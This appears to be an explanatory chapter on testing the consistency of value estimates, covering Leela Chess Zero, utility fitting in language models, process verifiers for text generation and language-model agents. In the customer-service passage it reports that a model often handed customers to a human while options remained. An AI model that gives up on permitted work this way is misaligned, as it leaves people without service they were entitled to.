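Chess programs can be tested for consistency without knowing the true value of any position. The game's result fixes the reward at 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no payoffs along the way and no discount. The zero-payoff equation then applies, with the sign reversed after each move because the other player is choosing. A position should therefore have the same evaluation before and after its best move, measured from the same player's side.

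In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran this test on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Leela combines a neural network with a tree search, which examined 400 nodes per evaluation in most of their tests. They compared Leela's evaluations before and after its recommended move in 400,000 positions from a game database. They also tested forced moves, where a player has only one legal option.

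| Change in evaluation greater than | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| After a forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Small changes are unavoidable because the outcome becomes less uncertain as a game goes on, and Fluri and colleagues didn't count them as failures. But in about 800 of the 400,000 positions (0.2%), the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated that Black had a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

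If the evaluation changes after a recommended move, the first evaluation may be wrong, the second may be wrong, or the move may be a mistake. Forced moves are a cleaner test because there is no choice to get wrong. If the evaluation changes after one, at least one of the two evaluations must be incorrect, though the check doesn't show which.

Passing would have been much weaker evidence than failing, because a program that scored every position 0, no matter who was winning, would pass both tests perfectly. The tests could rule out such a program only if they included final positions and compared their scores with the result of the game. Leela's playing strength is separate evidence that it does not score positions this way.

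Fluri and colleagues found that giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Failures plotted against search size on a log-log scale formed a nearly straight line, so each doubling of the search removed between roughly a third and a half of the failures. In a related test, which rotated or reflected boards without pawns, a search designed to find inconsistent positions found up to nine times more failures than random sampling did.

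These figures are for one program in 2023, run at settings chosen partly for speed. They show that an evaluator can be superhuman on average and still be badly wrong about particular positions, and that checking a simple consistency rule can reveal some of these positions without a stronger player.

### Do language models value means for their ends?

A language model has no equivalent of a game result to fix what its preferences should be. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore restricted where the reward could arise and fitted its size. They first asked models to choose between many pairs of states of the world and gave each state the utility that best explained the answers.

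For one experiment they designed 20 short processes, each with two possible starting states and two possible end states. A start might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending, and the other start a 20% chance. If a model values the starts only for what they lead to, and x and y are the utilities of the good and bad endings, then

U(first start) = 0.7x + 0.3y and U(second start) = 0.2x + 0.8y.

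Four measured utilities have to fit two free numbers, x and y, which leaves two equations that can fail. If the endings are worth 10 and 0, the starts must be worth 7 and 2. A model with a utility of 12 for the first start would fail, because an average of the endings can't be higher than 10. If the starts could also have their own rewards, there would be four free numbers and any set of utilities would pass.

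This count assumes that the fit includes no discount factor. Comparisons between outcomes don't determine where zero lies on the utility scale, so a fit that could adjust both the zero point and a discount factor could satisfy the two remaining equations. The only test left would be whether the discount factor lies between 0 and 1.

Mazeika and colleagues measured how far the utilities were from the best-fitting value function. This loss was substantially lower for models that scored higher on a broad exam of academic knowledge. As a control, they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The loss then remained high even for capable models.

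The control matters because an overly flexible fit would have worked equally well with either set of probabilities. The result is therefore evidence that larger models' utilities match realistic links between causes and effects. It doesn't establish that the models work out a starting state's value from its consequences. Text about careers usually presents both hard work and promotion as good, so a model could have learned a suitable utility for each separately. Its utilities would also fit badly with probabilities that made promotion less likely after hard work.

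The experiment also depends on the utilities meaningfully summarizing the models' choices, which later tests by Ajayi and colleagues put in doubt. Mazeika and colleagues' own data also suggest a looser link between utilities and free choices. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, even the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

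Another of their experiments tested how models discount delayed money. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different amount after 1 to 60 months, and found the delayed amount at which a model was indifferent. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a hyperbolic curve fitted the answers closely and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. A Bellman equation with one fixed γ assumes exponential discounting, so it would leave errors in these valuations even if the model valued money in a regular way.

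### Verifiers that score unfinished answers

Language models sometimes use a process verifier, a second model that scores partial answers so that a program can favour the promising ones. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses how small errors in these scores affect the finished text.

Their setting starts with a base model, π_ref, that writes a text in H steps. Each complete text has a final score, such as 1 for a program that works and 0 for one that doesn't. The aim is to produce texts with a probability proportional to the base model's probability times the final score. The true value V of an unfinished text is the average final score of the ways the base model might complete it. This is a value function for a fixed policy, with no discount and no reward before the end, so its Bellman equation is

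V(text) = Σ π_ref(next step | text) × V(text with that step added).

If a program chooses each step with a probability proportional to π_ref × V, the complete texts have exactly the desired probabilities. In practice, the program has to replace V with a verifier's estimate, V̂.

A verifier is consistent if V̂ satisfies the Bellman equation at every unfinished text. V̂ is then the exact value function for whatever final scores the verifier gives to complete texts. Consistency therefore restricts the values of unfinished texts, but the final scores can still be wrong.

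Consistency does limit how errors build up. Suppose V̂ is never more than κ times too high or κ times too low. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the damage by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Apart from a small sampling error that more computation can reduce, they prove that the distance from the desired distribution is at most:

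- H√(2 log κ) for any verifier;
- √(2 log κ) for a consistent verifier.

When κ = 1.01, every score is within about 1% of the truth, and the second limit is 0.14 for texts of any length. The first limit exceeds 1 for texts of eight or more steps, which makes it no constraint at all, because two distributions can be at most 1 apart.

The reason is a telescoping product. Let Z(text) be the sum of π_ref × V̂ over the possible next steps, which the program needs to make its probabilities add up to 1. The probability of writing a complete text is the product, over all its steps, of

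π_ref(step) × V̂(text after the step) / Z(text before the step).

If the verifier is consistent, Z equals V̂ for the text before the step. Each intermediate score then appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator and cancels, leaving the base model's probability times V̂(complete text)/V̂(empty text). If the verifier is inconsistent, each step leaves a factor V̂/Z, and many of these factors multiply together over a long text.

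Rohatgi and colleagues give a simple example of the damage a verifier's errors can do. The base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the aim is to avoid c. The true value of an unfinished text with no c in it is 2/3 raised to the number of letters still to come. Suppose the verifier's scores are correct except that they are 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. At every step the program then chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%, instead of 50%.

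In a text of 10,000 letters, this gives about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000. Random variation is usually only about 50, so the output would be easy to distinguish from the target. The verifier breaks the Bellman equation throughout, because the average score over possible next letters is 5% above the true value of the current text, while the verifier's score for that text is either 10% too high or exactly right.

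A consistent verifier can make the same 10% error without the error compounding. Suppose the final scores are 10% too high for complete texts that end in a, and each earlier score is the correct average of these final scores. Every unfinished text then has a score 5% too high, so these errors don't affect the choice between a and b. Only the last letter is biased, and the total variation distance is 0.024 for a text of any length, although the verifier still has the wrong objective.

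Some verifiers can be made consistent by construction, for example by training a second language model and multiplying the score at each step by the ratio of that model's probability for the step to the base model's. The second model's probabilities add up to 1, so the Bellman equation holds whatever the model has learned, and a consistency check can't reveal anything about the verifier. A verifier trained directly to predict final scores isn't guaranteed to be consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues cite evidence that verifiers built to be consistent guide individual steps better than directly trained ones, and their theorem offers an explanation.

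### Estimates, values and choices in language-model agents

Two papers from October 2026 study whether language-model agents act on their own estimates. Both compare what an agent does with what it should do given some set of beliefs and values, but neither tests a value function against the Bellman equation.

*Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) specifies the penalty for every move in advance, so the reward is known. One experiment simulates a coding agent and measures the penalty in minutes of work. Vatsa and Eiers asked a language model to estimate the probability of each outcome, then used a program to find the fastest plan under those estimates. The resulting plan took 29.9 minutes per task, the same as a plan based on the true probabilities. When a language model chose each move itself, tasks took an average of 32.2 to 33.0 minutes, or about 8 to 10%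 longer.

The estimates were therefore good enough, and the extra minutes came from turning them into decisions. Those decisions count as mistakes only because the researchers had chosen to judge them by minutes alone. An agent that also had another goal, such as avoiding a rare bad outcome, might have had good reasons to make the same choices.

The same paper puts a planner around a language model in a simulated telephone company's customer service. The planner uses probabilities from past conversations to decide which check to make next, and calls the language model only when the next move isn't clear. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, solved 31 of 114 tasks alone and 102 with the planner. The planner still solved 97 tasks when it made the checks in random order, so most of the gain seems to have come from completing the checks rather than from solving the Bellman equation to order them.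 In 76 of its 83 failures without the planner, the model had handed the customer to a human while there was still something to try.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had no fixed reward for their comparison. Their agent, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs about its situation from its internal activations, and used inverse reinforcement learning to find the state scores that best explained its own moves.

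With these beliefs and scores, they calculated how much expected value each move lost relative to the best available move. Over 3,194 decisions, this loss averaged 0.467 before the agent reasoned about its move and 0.268 afterwards. They fitted separate scores for the two stages, so part of the fall may come from a better fit rather than more consistent decisions. The fitted scores also explained behaviour only moderately well. On states left out of the fitting, the scores predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

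A small gap in this experiment means the agent's moves agree with scores derived from other moves it made. That can reveal regularities in its behaviour, but it can't show that the scores are right for the task. The method compares the scores of neighbouring squares without requiring them to satisfy the Bellman equation. Since the grid's transitions are known, a further test could check whether a single reward for reaching the goal explains all the scores.

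### Searching with an inconsistent evaluator

Chess programs usually search several moves ahead and use an evaluator's scores only where the search stops. This can correct for an inconsistent evaluator because the search uses the real transitions and any real rewards it reaches.

An agent in A uses the scores V̂ = (10, 2, 0), the true reward of 8 for entering G and γ = 0.5. If it looks one step ahead, staying is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and going to B is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. It stays, faces the same choice at the next step, and never reaches G.

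If the agent looks two steps ahead, it first works out better scores for the states it could reach next. The best continuation is worth 5 from A and 8 from B, because the search now includes the reward for entering G. Staying in A is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and going to B is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4. The agent goes to B and then to G, using the same faulty scores as before.

Looking n steps ahead is the same as applying the Bellman update n − 1 times and then choosing the best action under the new scores. Each update multiplies the largest value error by at most γ. After the last step of lookahead, each action's estimated value is off by at most γ^n D. An inferior action can look best only if its true value is within 2γ^n D of the best action's.

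In the example D is 6, so this margin is 6, 3 and 1.5 for searches of one, two and three steps. The true value of staying in A is 2 lower than that of leaving, so three steps are guaranteed to be enough, although two also suffice here. If the agent repeats the search at every step, its total discounted loss is at most 2γ^n D/(1 − γ). Since D is at most ε/(1 − γ), measuring the Bellman error in every state gives a guarantee about behaviour even when the true values are unknown.

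The guaranteed error margin shrinks slowly when the discount factor γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, halving it takes 69 more steps of search. Chess has no discount, so the guarantee does not improve with depth alone. Deeper search can still help if it reaches finished games or positions that are easier to evaluate. It can also do harm, because a search that picks the highest score among many positions tends to find those the evaluator overrates most.

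If the evaluator is already consistent with the reward that the search uses, further updates don't change the scores, so the search favours the same actions at every depth. If its preferences change as it gets deeper, that is another sign of inconsistency, but stable preferences don't show that the reward is right. For example, under the reverse-engineered reward of 5 for either action in A and −3 for either action in B, the scores (10, 2, 0) make staying in A the best choice however far ahead the agent looks.

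For text, Rohatgi and colleagues propose a search that can also go backwards. At each point, the search either adds a step or erases the latest one. It adds a given step with probability proportional to π_ref × V̂ for the longer text, and erases with probability proportional to V̂ for the current text. It can therefore use a later score to undo an earlier mistake. This helps even when a verifier's scores arrive one step late, because they are still informative about the previous step, though useless for choosing the next one.

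If each of these weights is multiplied by the base model's probability of the text the program is leaving, the weight for adding a step equals the weight for erasing it. In the long run, the program therefore moves equally often in both directions between any two neighbouring texts. The only move from a complete text is back, so the program visits each complete text in proportion to π_ref times its final score. If the final scores are exact, these are the desired proportions, whatever errors the verifier makes about unfinished texts. Larger errors only make the program take longer to reach these proportions.

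Backtracking requires extra computation, because the number of moves in one run grows roughly with H², and a run may stop at an unfinished text and have to start again. In tests with the three-letter task and small trained verifiers, backtracking came closer to the target than step-by-step writing, and the gap grew with the length of the text. In a test where a small language model wrote checks for Python functions, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of text lengths from about 92 to 70. It did slightly worse on the distribution of data types, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error.

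Both experiments used exact final scores. When only the verifier's own final scores are available, backtracking still stops errors from growing with the length of the text, but it can't recover the desired distribution. It will favour the complete texts that the verifier scores highly, however long it runs.
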